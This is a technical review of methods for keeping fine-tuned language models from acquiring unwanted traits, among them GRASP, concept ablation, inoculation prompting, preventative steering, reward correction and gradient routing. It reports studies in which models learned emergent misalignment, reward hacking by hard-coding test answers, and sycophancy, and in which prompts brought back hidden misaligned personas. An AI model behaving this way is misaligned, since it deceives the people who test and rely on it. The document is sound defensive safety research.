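With three passes, GRASP achieved 97% of the task improvement that ordinary fine-tuning produced in two. With two passes, it achieved 86%, about the same as the CAFT variants. The CAFT figures appear to come from Casademunt and colleagues' paper, so the training conditions may differ. A rate of 0.5% is about four answers in 800, so the misalignment gap between GRASP and the better version of CAFT is very small. The clearer result is that a third pass improved task performance without bringing the trait back, whereas a second pass with the labelled direction brought back most of it.

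The other two experiments used Qwen2.5-1.5B. In one, the researchers trained the model on 7,049 conversations containing subtly wrong medical advice. The "task" was to keep giving such advice on medical questions without becoming misaligned elsewhere. GPT-4o scored the medical answers from 0 to 5.

The last experiment used real posts from Reddit's finance forums. GPT-4o had classified 2,385 of them as right-leaning and 1,022 as neutral. After training, the model continued 600 prompts about political subjects such as immigration and gun control. A right-leaning continuation scored 1, a left-leaning one 0, and a neutral or mixed one 0.5. GPT-4o also rated the substance of the model's financial advice from 0 to 5.

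As baselines, the researchers took a direction from the first run's weights and removed it from the activations, either during a new training run or only when the trained model generated text.

| Method | Medical data: misaligned answers | Medical data: task score | Reddit data: political score | Reddit data: task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | – | 0.336 | 1.69 |
| Ordinary LoRA | 2.7% | 2.28 | 0.473 | 0.77 |
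| Activation ablation during training | 1.3% | 2.85 | 0.459 | 0.87 |
| Activation ablation after training | 0.3% | 1.18 | 0.416 | 0.82 |
| GRASP | 0.5% | 2.28 | 0.397 | 0.99 |

On the medical data, GRASP cut misalignment to about a fifth and kept the task score. On the Reddit data, it reduced the political drift by 55%. But training on Reddit posts made the model much worse at financial advice, so by this measure the model had learned nothing useful for GRASP to preserve. GRASP recovered only some of the loss.

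A developer could also have filtered the Reddit dataset, because GPT-4o had already marked the right-leaning posts. Deleting them would have left 1,022 neutral posts. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues did not compare GRASP with filtering in any of the experiments, so they don't show when GRASP is the better choice for data like this.

### Concept ablation fine-tuning

CAFT needs a direction for the unwanted concept before the protected training run begins. Casademunt and colleagues found candidates by interpreting the model's activations. One version takes them from principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, and the other from a sparse autoencoder. Someone then has to judge which candidates stand for the unwanted concept. During fine-tuning, chosen layers replace each activation vector h with

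h − (h · d) d

where d is the concept's direction, with length one. If h is (3, 4) and d is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). The model cannot use the concept to predict the training examples, so training has no reason to strengthen its connection to the task. After training, the developer removes the ablation and deploys the model as usual.

Drake and Eberstadt (2026) report in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* that CAFT with principal components reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and about sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B. Schreiber and Goldstein judge that CAFT balances safety and task performance better than stopping training early, but they note that it requires interpretability work on each new model. Early stopping doesn't, but it depends on misalignment appearing late in training, as it did in their runs.

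Ablating features during fine-tuning can work even when ablating them afterward does not. *Learning from Negative Examples* (Enkhbayar, 2025), a small single-author study, fine-tuned models of up to three billion parameters on vulnerable code with warnings not to use it. The models learned to write such code anyway. Setting four related sparse-autoencoder features to zero while a trained model generated text left the rate of vulnerable code at 88%. Holding the same features at zero during fine-tuning reduced the rate to 0%, with a modest loss of general coding ability.

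Other studies found that ablation after training is partly effective. Drake and Eberstadt removed a misalignment direction from a model trained on bad medical advice, and its misalignment rate fell from 21.4% to 9.8%. A fine-tuned model has had time to develop several mechanisms that produce the same behaviour, and removing one leaves the others. Ablation during training can prevent these mechanisms from forming.

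### Removing a correlation or removing a concept

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues argue that removing the concept goes too far. A model may have to use the concept of a malicious author to recognize a phishing message or review code for sabotage. The developer wants to undo the link between that concept and the training task and keep what the model had learned before.

Suppose a model relies on a concept with strength 2, and ordinary fine-tuning raises this to 7. GRASP is meant to hold the strength at 2. Ablation after training sets it to 0 permanently. CAFT sets it to 0 only during training, so the deployed model still has the concept. The drawback of CAFT is that the model has to learn the task without using the concept.

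In the medical experiment, permanent ablation had clear side effects. The model refused 65 of the 800 general questions, compared with 10 for GRASP, and engaged with only 33% of the medical ones. Ablation during training did not have these side effects and achieved the highest task score. So the experiment supports the objection to permanent ablation but not to ablation during training.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) provides stronger evidence that temporary ablation can have drawbacks. Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B read identical text under system prompts that described the writer as either reckless or careful, and took four directions from the difference in activations at each of three layers. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing random directions left the rate at 27.5%. But the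 score for the narrow behaviour in the training data also fell, from 0.902 to 0. Since that behaviour was giving bad advice, the model may not have been able to learn it without the persona. Nadaf could not tell whether he had removed a misaligned persona or the ability to represent a bad character at all.

When Nadaf removed the same directions from the weight gradients, misalignment hardly changed, from 26.7% to 26.6%. This may be because the pretrained weights can already produce the persona. Training could then bring it out just by changing the inputs to those weights, which is still possible when the updates can't write along those directions. Any method that leaves the concept in place may have this weakness.

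The result does not directly test GRASP, which takes its directions from the weight changes of a first run. In a closer test, Nadaf built eight directions from the weight changes of three finished fine-tunes and kept a new run from writing along them. The misalignment rate fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%, far less than in GRASP's experiments. However, his directions were common to several datasets, while GRASP finds a separate pair of directions for each matrix from the dataset being trained on.

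### When the strongest direction is the task

GRASP would fail in the two-by-two example if (2, 2; 0, 0) were the task, the same in every example, and the rest came from the trait. The full gradients would be the same as before, so GRASP would choose the same direction, block the task and leave the trait. This could happen when the task is simple and uniform, such as putting every answer in one format, or when the trait is weak compared with the task's strongest component.

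Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest looking for a gap in the singular values. On the medical data, the strongest term accounted for 60% of the variance in the updates and was 2.3 times as strong as the next on average. On the Reddit data, it accounted for 63% and was 2.8 times as strong. The remaining values declined smoothly. But a gap shows only that one direction dominates, not whether it represents a persona, the task or something else the examples share. In the Reddit data, that direction could partly represent the posts' casual tone.

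Their best evidence is that blocking the direction removed the misalignment and preserved performance on the coding task, which would be unlikely if the direction had represented the task. However, a developer gets this evidence only after the second run, and only with tests for both the trait and the task.

Other studies raise doubts about whether the persona produces the larger gradients. Misalignment appeared late in Schreiber and Goldstein's runs, although a change in the weights may build up for some time before it alters a model's answers. Nadaf measured how far the first training step would move Qwen2.5-14B toward misaligned answers. Insecure code moved it further than the educational version, but the difference was only about 7% of the effect they shared. Relative to the size of the step, ordinary chat data had a slightly larger effect than insecure code. His fine-tuned models showed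 little misalignment, though, so the persona might be more prominent in models that become more misaligned.

The bound gives some guarantee as long as a is greater than 2m/√r, so the persona need not be stronger than the whole task. With 100 components, the threshold is a fifth of the average task gradient, which a faint trace shared by every example could exceed.

### When the trait has many directions

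A trait may also occupy several directions. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues extend their theorem to a persona with k directions, for which GRASP would block the k strongest terms. A developer would choose k by looking across many matrices for a recurring gap after the k-th singular value. All three experiments used k = 1.

Drake and Eberstadt compared the misalignment directions that four kinds of bad data produced in Qwen2.5-32B, after correcting for the fact that activations vary more along some directions than others. Directions from repeated training runs on insecure code had cosines of 0.75 to 0.84 with each other. The cosine between the code and medical directions was about 0.27, and the other pairs of datasets had cosines between 0.03 and 0.12. A direction found with one dataset may therefore offer little protection when a developer trains on another. GRASP partly avoids this problem because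 it derives new directions from each dataset.

The training method also matters. Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned all the model's weights on bad medical advice, then kept only the strongest singular terms of the weight change. Misalignment grew steadily as they kept more terms, so no single term carried the trait. GRASP's experiments all used LoRA, which limits the number of terms, so the assumption of one dominant persona direction may not hold for full fine-tuning.

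A model can also learn new directions if it trains for long enough. *BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) chose 20 sparse-autoencoder features that could both cause and repair misalignment in Llama-3.1-8B, then added a penalty to the loss whenever fine-tuning moved one of them in the harmful direction. Across six kinds of bad data, this reduced emergent misalignment by 93% but weakened the narrow behaviour in the data by only about 4%. The two are therefore at least partly separable, even though Nadaf's stricter ablation removed both.

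The misalignment gradually returned when training continued for more passes, even when Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze all the layers after the penalized one. They then searched the penalized layer again and found other features that could control the behaviour. Blocking these along with the original features kept misalignment lower. The labelled direction in the insecure-code experiment failed in much the same way on its second pass. GRASP had not failed by its third pass, but that result comes from one model and one dataset, and the theorem covers only the blocked component.

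Steering a model away from a direction is riskier than removing the direction. When Drake and Eberstadt steered a seven-billion-parameter model away from its misalignment direction during training on bad medical advice, misalignment rose from about 24% to 50%. They think training overcompensated for the steering. Steering along random directions did not increase misalignment.

### When nobody knows what to look for

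GRASP's main advantage over CAFT is that developers can use it without knowing which trait the data carry. The developers who first trained models on insecure code did not expect broad misalignment, so they would not have known which concept to ablate with CAFT.

But GRASP returns a direction whether or not the data contain an unwanted trait. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues note that their bound guarantees nothing when its assumptions fail, which they regard as a strength because the theorem is then uninformative rather than false. The algorithm gives no warning in that case and still projects out the strongest direction. None of the three experiments used clean data, so it is unknown how much harm GRASP would do as a routine precaution. The theory suggests that the harm would be small for a varied task and large for a uniform one.

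Gilligan-Lee and colleagues recommend inspecting the direction and using domain knowledge to decide whether to remove it. A developer could do this by adding only the strongest term to the original model and reading the resulting model's answers to a wide range of questions. This brings back some of the human judgement that CAFT requires, though the developer examines one candidate instead of many.

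Confirming that the trait is gone is also difficult. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on mixtures in which only 5% of the data was insecure code. The models gave misaligned answers when asked to format them as Python strings, which resembles the coding data. GRASP's result of 0.0% on insecure code comes from eight questions unrelated to code, so the model could still be misaligned when a prompt looks more like its training data.

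## Prompts, steering and reward corrections that keep the data

GRASP and CAFT block learning along an unwanted direction. Other update-level methods don't block it, but temporarily supply the trait through another source, such as an instruction in the prompt. For example, if a training response flatters the user and the prompt includes an instruction to flatter, the model already predicts flattery, so the prediction gap is small and training should change the weights little. The developer then removes the instruction before deployment, and ideally the model has not learned to flatter without it.

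A steering vector or a reward correction can serve the same purpose. Bhalla and colleagues treat prompts, steering, reward corrections and data filtering as four ways of cancelling the same term in a formula.

### How reward tilts a model

The formula starts from a policy π₀, the model's probability distribution over responses y to a prompt x. Training maximizes the average reward r, minus a penalty of β times the KL divergence from π₀, which measures how far the new policy has moved. The policy that does best on this objective is

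π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

Training multiplies the starting probability of each response by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then rescales the results to sum to one. Bhalla and colleagues call this an exponential tilt, and a smaller β allows a stronger tilt.

A single reward usually combines several qualities, such as accuracy, politeness and length. If c is the score that a classifier for concept i would give a response, and the reward is the sum of the logarithms of these scores, then

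log π*(y | x) = log π₀(y | x) + (1/β) Σᵢ log cᵢ(x, y) + constant

An unwanted trait u contributes one term, log c_u. Each method cancels that term in a different place:

- reward correction replaces r with r − λs, where s estimates log c_u and λ sets the strength;
- inoculation prompting adds an instruction that makes responses with the trait more likely before training starts, by about the same amount;
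- preventative steering does this with a vector added to the activations;
- data filtering removes the examples or tokens in which the trait predicts the preferred response, so the term drops out of the reward.

### Two responses to a poem

Suppose a user asks for comments on a poem. Response A gives useful criticism and response B flatters. The model starts out equally likely to give either, and β is 1. A earns a reward of 1 for usefulness, and B earns 2 for flattery. Training multiplies the odds of B by e^(2 − 1), or about 2.7, so the model flatters 73% of the time. Subtracting the flattery score leaves A with a reward of 1 and B with 0. Training on these rewards instead divides the odds of B by about 2.7, so the model flatters 27% of the time.

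An inoculation prompt can reach the same result. Suppose the training data contain the two responses in the proportions that the uncorrected reward favours, 73% B and 27% A. An instruction to flatter multiplies the odds of B by e², or about 7.4, so with it the untrained model gives B 88% of the time. To match the data, training has to make the model less flattering by dividing the odds of B by 2.7. If this change carries over to the ordinary prompt, where the odds were even, the model flatters 27% of the time.

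The result depends on how strongly the instruction brings out the trait.

| Instruction during training | Flattery with the instruction, before training | Flattery without it, after training |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for the opposite | 12% | 95% |
| None | 50% | 73% |
| Asks weakly for flattery | 73% | 50% |
| Asks for flattery | 88% | 27% |
| Asks strongly for flattery | 95% | 12% |

This calculation assumes that what the model learns with the instruction carries over in full to prompts without it. A model could instead learn to behave differently depending on the prompt.

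It also assumes a fixed set of responses to imitate. In reinforcement learning the reward is fixed instead, so the formula gives the same tilt with or without the instruction. Yet Dubiński and colleagues report that MacDiarmid and colleagues found inoculation prompting substantially reduced emergent misalignment in reinforcement learning. The explanation there is probably closer to the one Betley and colleagues gave for the educational dataset, which is that a hack the prompt allows is not a sign of bad character.

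For DPO, Bhalla and colleagues build the cancellation into the loss:

loss = −log σ(βΔ + λΔA)

Here σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. Δ measures how far training has shifted the model toward the preferred response, and ΔA measures how strongly the instruction or vector alone favours that response. If ΔA is large, the loss is already low and its gradient is small.

### Inoculation prompting

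Two teams published inoculation prompting in October 2025, in papers with the same main title. The developer edits each training prompt to include an instruction to show the unwanted trait, leaves the responses unchanged, fine-tunes as usual and deploys the model without the instruction.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) began with a case where filtering whole examples cannot work. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics questions whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters, and the model learned both habits. When they trained it with the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered new questions in English and still often used capitals, though somewhat less than without the prompt. In Qwen2.5-7B, the prompt did not reduce the use of capitals.

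They then used one instruction, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", against emergent misalignment from three datasets. One contained insecure code, another contained reward hacks, and the third contained only odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, so a filter would have found nothing harmful in it. The instruction greatly reduced misalignment for all three, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour in the data.

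The instruction has to describe the trait. A placebo prompt that resembled a successful one, but did not mention errors in the code, failed to prevent misalignment. In another test, Tan and colleagues first taught Qwen2.5-7B that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish. The prompt "You are Bob" then worked about as well as a direct instruction to speak Spanish. A similar association between Alice and capital letters worked less well. These results suggest that an inoculation prompt works by making the trait expected, not merely by making the training prompts look different from later ones. The earlier experiment with GPT-4o-mini was the reverse case, in which removing an instruction to pass the tests made honest solutions teach more hacking.

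Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method on four tasks. In the hardest, they trained Qwen2-7B only on coding solutions that cheated by hard-coding the expected answer, so a perfect filter would have left no data. With two of the four instructions they tried, the trained model solved more problems correctly than it had before training, presumably because even the cheating solutions taught it to follow instructions and write valid code.

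They also checked whether instructions that bring out a behaviour more strongly before training are better at preventing it, as the worked example predicts.

| Unwanted behaviour | Model | Correlation between eliciting and preventing it |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-coding the test answer | Mixtral | 0.57 |
| Agreeing with a user's wrong answer | Gemma 2B | 0.57 |
| Rating restaurant reviews higher if they mention ambiance | Llama 3 8B | 0.90 |
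| Insulting replies on Reddit | Qwen2-7B | 0.69 |

A developer can therefore rank candidate instructions without training on each one. The ranking failed for hard-coding in Qwen2-7B, a base model that did not follow any of the instructions before training. Small changes in wording can also matter more than a developer would expect from the ranking. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced sycophancy, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective.

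Wichers and colleagues also found that two of the six models they tested became more likely to show the bad behaviour when a user asked for it, and one of these complied more often with unrelated harmful requests. Adding the instruction to clean data did not significantly harm task performance, although it reduced general instruction-following in the Reddit experiment. Their early results suggest that the protection weakens with longer training, perhaps because the model's interpretation of the instruction changes. A developer also has to know about the trait in advance to write the instruction.

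### Traits that return with the right prompt

A model that learns to show a trait only when the prompt asks for it still has the trait. Tan and colleagues found that telling an inoculated model that it writes insecure code could bring back broad misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues got the same effect from harmless system prompts, including one that asked the model to be truth-seeking. These prompts did not have this effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on a version trained on secure code.

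Their most striking case used 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. After ordinary training, GPT-4.1 called itself Hitler in 31% of answers to questions in the same unusual format as the 90 examples. Training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" almost eliminated this in nine of ten runs. But when the researchers put the instruction back, those models called themselves Hitler nearly every time. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters often triggered the persona. After training with a differently worded inoculation prompt, only very similar prompts triggered it.

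The problem was smaller when the model had written its own training responses under the inoculation prompt. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, then tested it for broader misalignment with the inoculation prompt in place. It gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time after training on its own responses and 21.6% after training on Qwen's. With harmless variants of the prompt, the version trained on its own responses showed no misalignment. Training on its own responses also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B. In both of these models, more surprising training data produced more of this hidden misalignment, as one would expect if the prompt had left more for the weights to learn. Including the reasoning behind each response also reduced the misalignment.

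Diluting bad data with good data leaves triggers similar to those left by inoculation. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions, but 1.4% to 8.7% of its answers were misaligned on three versions of those questions that mentioned fishing, seafood or the maritime industry. After any of these methods, a safety test should include prompts that resemble the training data and the inoculation prompt.

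### Preventative steering

Preventative steering puts the trait into the model's activations instead of its prompt. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced it in 2025, along with persona vectors, which are directions for traits such as sycophancy or a tendency to make things up. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) describes how to build one. A language model answers questions under a system prompt that calls for the trait, then under one that calls for its opposite. A judge discards answers that don't fit. The model that the developer wants to protect then reads both sets, and the vector at each layer is

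v = average activations on answers with the trait − average activations on answers without it

During fine-tuning, the developer adds a multiple of v to the activations at a chosen layer, which pushes the model toward the unwanted trait. The developer stops adding it after training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that with the vector added, the model can fit the data without shifting along that direction itself.

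In the earlier example, ordinary fine-tuning raised a concept from strength 2 to strength 7, and CAFT held it at 0 during training. Preventative steering adds 5 during training, which brings the concept to the 7 that fits the data. Training therefore doesn't raise it further, and the strength returns to 2 when the developer removes the vector. If the developer added too much, training would weaken the concept to compensate, and removing the vector would leave its strength below 2.

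Steering the wrong way is worse. If the developer subtracts 3 during training, training has to raise the strength in the weights by 8 to reach 7, and the strength ends up at 10 when the steering stops. Drake and Eberstadt suspected this kind of overcompensation in their steering experiment.

According to *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026), Chen and colleagues favoured the method because it preserved the model's capabilities, but they did not test whether it weakened refusals of harmful requests. This matters because steering a finished model can weaken its safeguards even when it works on the intended trait. Adding a vector throughout training could have similar effects, which might stay in the weights after the vector is removed.

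Unlike an instruction, a steering vector has an adjustable strength and doesn't depend on the model understanding the prompt. But it requires access to the model's activations, and the developer has to choose a layer and a strength.

### Subtracting a concept from the reward

In reward correction, the developer scores each response for the unwanted concept and subtracts a multiple of that score from the response's reward. The score could be the activation of a sparse-autoencoder feature, the output of a probe, or the projection of the model's activations onto a steering vector. DPO has no separate reward, so the correction applies to the difference between the preferred and rejected responses.

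The developer can subtract more of a trait than the data contain, or reverse the sign of the correction to strengthen the trait. Bhalla and colleagues reversed the correction to make Llama-3.1-8B more playful. Playfulness rose steadily as the correction got stronger, while the model's score on a set of capability tests fell roughly in proportion.

The correction removes whatever the score measures, which may include something useful. In the poem example, suppose the score also counts the polite tone of the useful criticism as half a point of flattery. Subtracting the score leaves a reward of 0.5 for A and 0 for B, and the model flatters 38% of the time instead of 27%. A better estimate of the concept would fix this error, unless useful criticism itself requires some of the trait.

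### Five planted traits

Bhalla and colleagues compared the methods on Llama-3.1-8B, using five traits they planted in the data: cheerfulness, formality, overconfidence, avoiding conflict, and working the word "goblin" into explanations. For each trait, they rewrote the responses to about 5% of the prompts in a supervised fine-tuning dataset. They also replaced about 5% of the pairs in a preference dataset with pairs in which only the preferred response showed the trait. They then applied each method during preference training.

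Inoculation prompting, steering and reward correction all reduced the traits fairly consistently, though the size of the reduction varied by trait. Token filtering was less reliable for every trait except the goblins, which depend on a particular word, probably because a broad trait has no particular words to cut. Poor detection seems an unlikely cause, since the directions the researchers used to find each trait could identify whole responses that showed it with F1 scores of at least 0.96.

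The comparison does not show how these methods would compare with ordinary filtering. The researchers knew which examples they had altered, so filtering out whole examples would have worked perfectly, leaving a standard training run on clean data. They therefore tested only token filtering. A developer with a real dataset has no list of altered examples.

The other methods also had an advantage because the researchers could write an instruction and build a direction for exactly the trait they had planted. Models from the GPT-4.1 family wrote the planted responses and the examples used to build the directions, and also graded the results. The directions may therefore fit these traits better than they would fit natural ones.

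### Real preference data

A harder test used Dolci, the preference dataset of about 260,000 pairs behind OLMo 3. It had no planted traits, so Bhalla and colleagues first had to find out what a model would learn from it. They grouped the features of a sparse autoencoder into clusters and looked for clusters that were more active in the preferred responses than in the rejected ones. These differences closely predicted how the model's answers changed after preference training (R² = 0.90). They were less accurate at predicting changes on particular kinds of prompt (R² = 0.58).

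One change was heavier formatting. The researchers targeted bold type, tables, emoji, horizontal rules and em dashes one at a time, and counted all five in the answers. Token filtering and reward correction worked best here, usually returning formatting to near its level before preference training with little loss of accuracy. Token filtering did better than it had with cheerfulness, probably because formatting sits in identifiable tokens.

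But targeting one kind of formatting usually reduced the others too. A linear probe for bold type, for example, partly measured style in general. Sparse-autoencoder features were more precise but removed less of the targeted formatting, perhaps because each feature covered only some uses of it. The independence assumption fails here because the different kinds of formatting tend to appear together. A developer who wants less formatting of every kind may welcome the side effect, but one who wants to keep tables would not.

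Training on Dolci also weakened safeguards, because some preferred responses complied with harmful requests. Reward correction was the most consistent remedy across four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. It increased refusals of harmful requests while largely avoiding refusals of harmless ones. A stronger reward correction could make the model refuse more than it did before training, whereas filtering could only stop it from learning to comply. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement, and the researchers dropped it from this experiment.

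How well steering worked depended on how it was applied. Bhalla and colleagues first added a refusal direction while the model trained on the preferred responses. This made the direction less effective at producing refusals afterwards, and they suggest that the model had learned to work around it. Adding the direction on the rejected responses instead worked better. They think reward correction avoids much of this problem because it lets training determine how the model changes, instead of forcing a change at one layer.

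The methods did worst on behaviours tied to particular kinds of prompt. After preference training, the model wrote questionable fan fiction, recognized which benchmark a question came from, invented links to support resources on sensitive subjects, and flattered users who proposed speculative physics. The researchers report only the best method for each behaviour, which makes the methods look better. All four behaviours became less common on average, but only the drop in invented links was statistically reliable.

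The researchers deleted the preference pairs that matched the fan fiction behaviour, but the behaviour still increased somewhat during training. They found many more similar examples in OLMo's supervised fine-tuning data, and suggest that other preference pairs had strengthened a tendency the model already had.

Sycophancy had a similar history. The model already scored high on general sycophancy tests before preference training, and Dolci contained few clear examples of sycophancy outside physics. Increasing the reward correction brought sycophancy back to roughly its level before preference training but no lower, and strong corrections also made the model less accurate.

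## Sending unwanted updates into removable parameters

Inoculation prompts, steering vectors and reward corrections aim to stop a model's weights from picking up a trait at all. Gradient routing lets the model learn the trait, but mostly in a small set of parameters that the developer deletes after training. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method.

### Set aside, route, delete

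The version for language models has three steps:

- Expand: the developer adds new neurons, with random weights, to some of the model's layers.
- Route: the model trains from scratch on all the data. Text that someone has flagged as unwanted updates only the new neurons in those layers, and all other text updates everything.
- Ablate: the developer deletes the new neurons, then trains the model briefly on ordinary text to repair the damage.

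Let g be an example's gradient, split into a part for the parameters the developer will keep and a part for those set aside. In simplified form, a training step is

θ(kept) ← θ(kept) − η · m · g(kept)

θ(aside) ← θ(aside) − η · g(aside)

where m is 1 for ordinary text and 0 for flagged text. A developer can also make m negative for flagged text, which pushes the kept parameters away from it, much like the suppression steps of Glarou and Jaggi. Both sets of parameters take part in every prediction, whatever the value of m.

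Cloud and colleagues first tried this on a model with 28 million parameters and simple children's stories. They wanted to remove the model's ability to predict stories that mention forests or trees, which made up 20% of the data. When they flagged every such story, filtering was the most robust method. When they flagged only some of them and treated the rest as ordinary text, routing removed more of the ability than filtering did, even after they retrained the model on 64 forest stories. But routing also made the model worse at predicting the other stories, and this decline grew with the amount of text routed.

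### How unflagged examples end up in the same place

A developer who can flag bad examples could delete them, so routing is useful mainly for the examples nobody flagged. Cloud and colleagues propose that the set-aside neurons absorb much of what those examples teach. Training on flagged text first builds useful features in these neurons. Since the neurons are also active on unflagged text, their features help predict the unflagged bad examples. This reduces the prediction error on those examples, so the kept parameters get a weaker training signal to learn the same thing.

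A model with two weights shows the effect. Suppose its tendency to show a trait is a + b, where a is a kept weight, b is a set-aside weight and both start at zero. Every bad example pushes the total toward 1, by an amount proportional to the remaining gap, 1 − a − b. A flagged example moves only b, while an unflagged one moves a and b equally. If a share f of the bad examples carry flags, then a moves by 1 − f for every unit that b moves. Once the gap has closed, the trait that survives the deletion of b is

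a = (1 − f) / (2 − f)

With filtering, the model trains only on the unflagged bad examples, and given enough training they close the whole gap by themselves.

| Share of bad examples flagged | Trait left after filtering | Trait left after routing |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.33 |
| 20% | 1 | 0.44 |
| 0% | 1 | 0.50 |

The example exaggerates the weakness of filtering, because a few missed examples might not be enough to close the gap. The last row shows that deleting part of a network lowers a trait even if the developer never routed anything there, so a fair test needs a control with the same deletion but no routing.

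Absorption can also extend to text with a related meaning. In a model with 303 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed only the token "California" to a single dimension of the activations. After training, that dimension also aligned with the tokens for Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, which they had not routed.

The researchers then routed updates from 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome", into set-aside neurons in a model with 700 million parameters. Deleting those neurons at first raised the loss by 1.94 on ordinary web text and 1.69 on virology, so the deletion damaged the model in general. After a short repair on web text and retraining on two virology documents, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on virology and 0.03 above it on web text. The virology figure barely changed when the researchers excluded the 20 words from the measurement, which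 suggests that the neurons had held more than information about those words.

Results from DEMix, an older modular design, suggest that absorption requires the removable module to be active on unflagged bad examples. DEMix trains separate modules on flagged and unflagged text and uses only one of them for each prediction. When labels were incomplete, deleting the module for flagged text did not remove the ability. That module had never been active on the unflagged bad examples, so it could not have reduced their prediction gap.

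### Selective gradient masking

*Gradient Routing* blocked the gradients that flow back through activations. This also changes the gradients in every earlier layer, and flagged text can still update some of the kept parameters. *Beyond Data Filtering* fixes both problems with a variant called selective gradient masking. For flagged text, it computes all the gradients normally, then sets those of the kept parameters to zero before the update. The removable parameters belong to a few neurons and attention heads in every layer.

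The method divides the training data into three groups instead of two:

| Training text | Set-aside part active in the prediction? | Parameters that the text updates |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as unwanted | Yes | Set-aside only |
| Uncertain or unlabelled | Yes | All |
| Confidently labelled as clean | No | Kept only |

Training on the clean group prepares the model to have the set-aside part deleted. That part is off for this text, so the kept parameters learn to work without it.

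The first experiment used a model with 64 million parameters, trained on the same kind of children's stories in English and Spanish. To remove Spanish, the researchers set aside one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 neurons in each layer. They left a varying share of the Spanish text unflagged. Filtering quickly became less effective when it missed even a little Spanish, while masking declined much more slowly. With 1% of the Spanish text unflagged, masking removed Spanish almost as well as a perfect filter. The masked model's English was about as good as the imperfectly filtered model's was after 80% of its training.

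The researchers also estimated how much Spanish leaked into the kept parameters. In one run, 20% of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, was unflagged. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model trained on all the English text and only 965,000 tokens of Spanish, a leakage of about 0.7%. With filtering, leakage is 100% by definition, since the model learns normally from everything the filter misses. Masking kept leakage between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unflagged, and leakage fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. But Spanish and English are unusually easy to tell apart, and a subject that shares its vocabulary with the rest of the data might leak more.

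A second experiment, on English Wikipedia, had more natural label errors. Wikipedia's own classifier assigned each article to a topic, and the aim was to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. A model can still learn some biology from articles filed under medicine or chemistry. The researchers therefore compared masking with two filters, a weak one that deleted only the biology articles and a strict one that also deleted medicine, chemistry and environment. For each method, the table shows what share of its full training computation a model trained on unfiltered text would need to predict each kind of text equally well.

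| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | General subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 5% | 93% | 110% |
| Strict filter | 4% | 33% | 115% |
| Selective gradient masking | 1% | 62% | 95% |

Masking removed more biology than the strict filter and preserved more of the neighbouring subjects. Compared with the weak filter, it removed more biology but also much more medicine and chemistry. *Beyond Data Filtering* argues that masking is still the better trade-off, because it left less biology than the weak filter did at any given level of skill in the neighbouring subjects. But a developer who mainly wants to preserve medicine might prefer the weak filter, which also removed nearly all the biology by this measure.

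The paper puts the computation penalty on general subjects at 5% in one place and 6% in another, relative to an unfiltered model. The gap to the filtered models is wider because those models used the computation saved on biology to train on other text.

The researchers then tried to restore the lost biology knowledge by further training. A model treated with the unlearning method RMU returned to the unfiltered model's level after 50 steps (13 million tokens of biology). The masked model needed 350 steps (92 million tokens), seven times as many, but the strictly filtered model also needed 350 and the weakly filtered one 325. Masking was therefore far more durable than unlearning, but about as durable as filtering. The masked model also began with slightly worse general ability, which could have slowed its relearning. When compared with filtered models that had been undertrained to match its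 general ability, it took about as long as the weakly filtered one but recovered faster at first, which suggests that some of the biology was easier to restore than the rest.

### Does routing beat filtering?

Nardo (2025), in *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*, made the general case for routing on a research forum shortly before these results came out. His first argument is the one about imperfect labels. By his reading of the charts, when half of the forest stories were flagged, deleting the set-aside neurons raised the loss on such stories by about 0.5, while filtering raised it by about 0.3. His second argument is that routing makes it easier to give different users different models. A company might want to give virologists a model that knows virology and everyone else a model that doesn't. With N sensitive subjects there are 2^N possible combinations, and filtering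 needs a separate training run for each. Routing could produce them all from one run, with one removable part per subject. His third argument is that a developer could weaken a removable part gradually and watch how the model's behaviour changes, which is impossible if the knowledge is spread throughout the network.

In a comment on the post, Sanderson objected that leading companies care a lot about performance, which routing had reduced. The reduction was small, but the model was also small. For openly released models, he thought the virology result was weak compared with what O'Brien and colleagues had achieved by filtering. He accepted that routing is often feasible when thorough filtering isn't, and saw this as its main benefit. Another commenter on Nardo's post expected the bad knowledge to leak into earlier layers, because gradients pass back through the set-aside weights.

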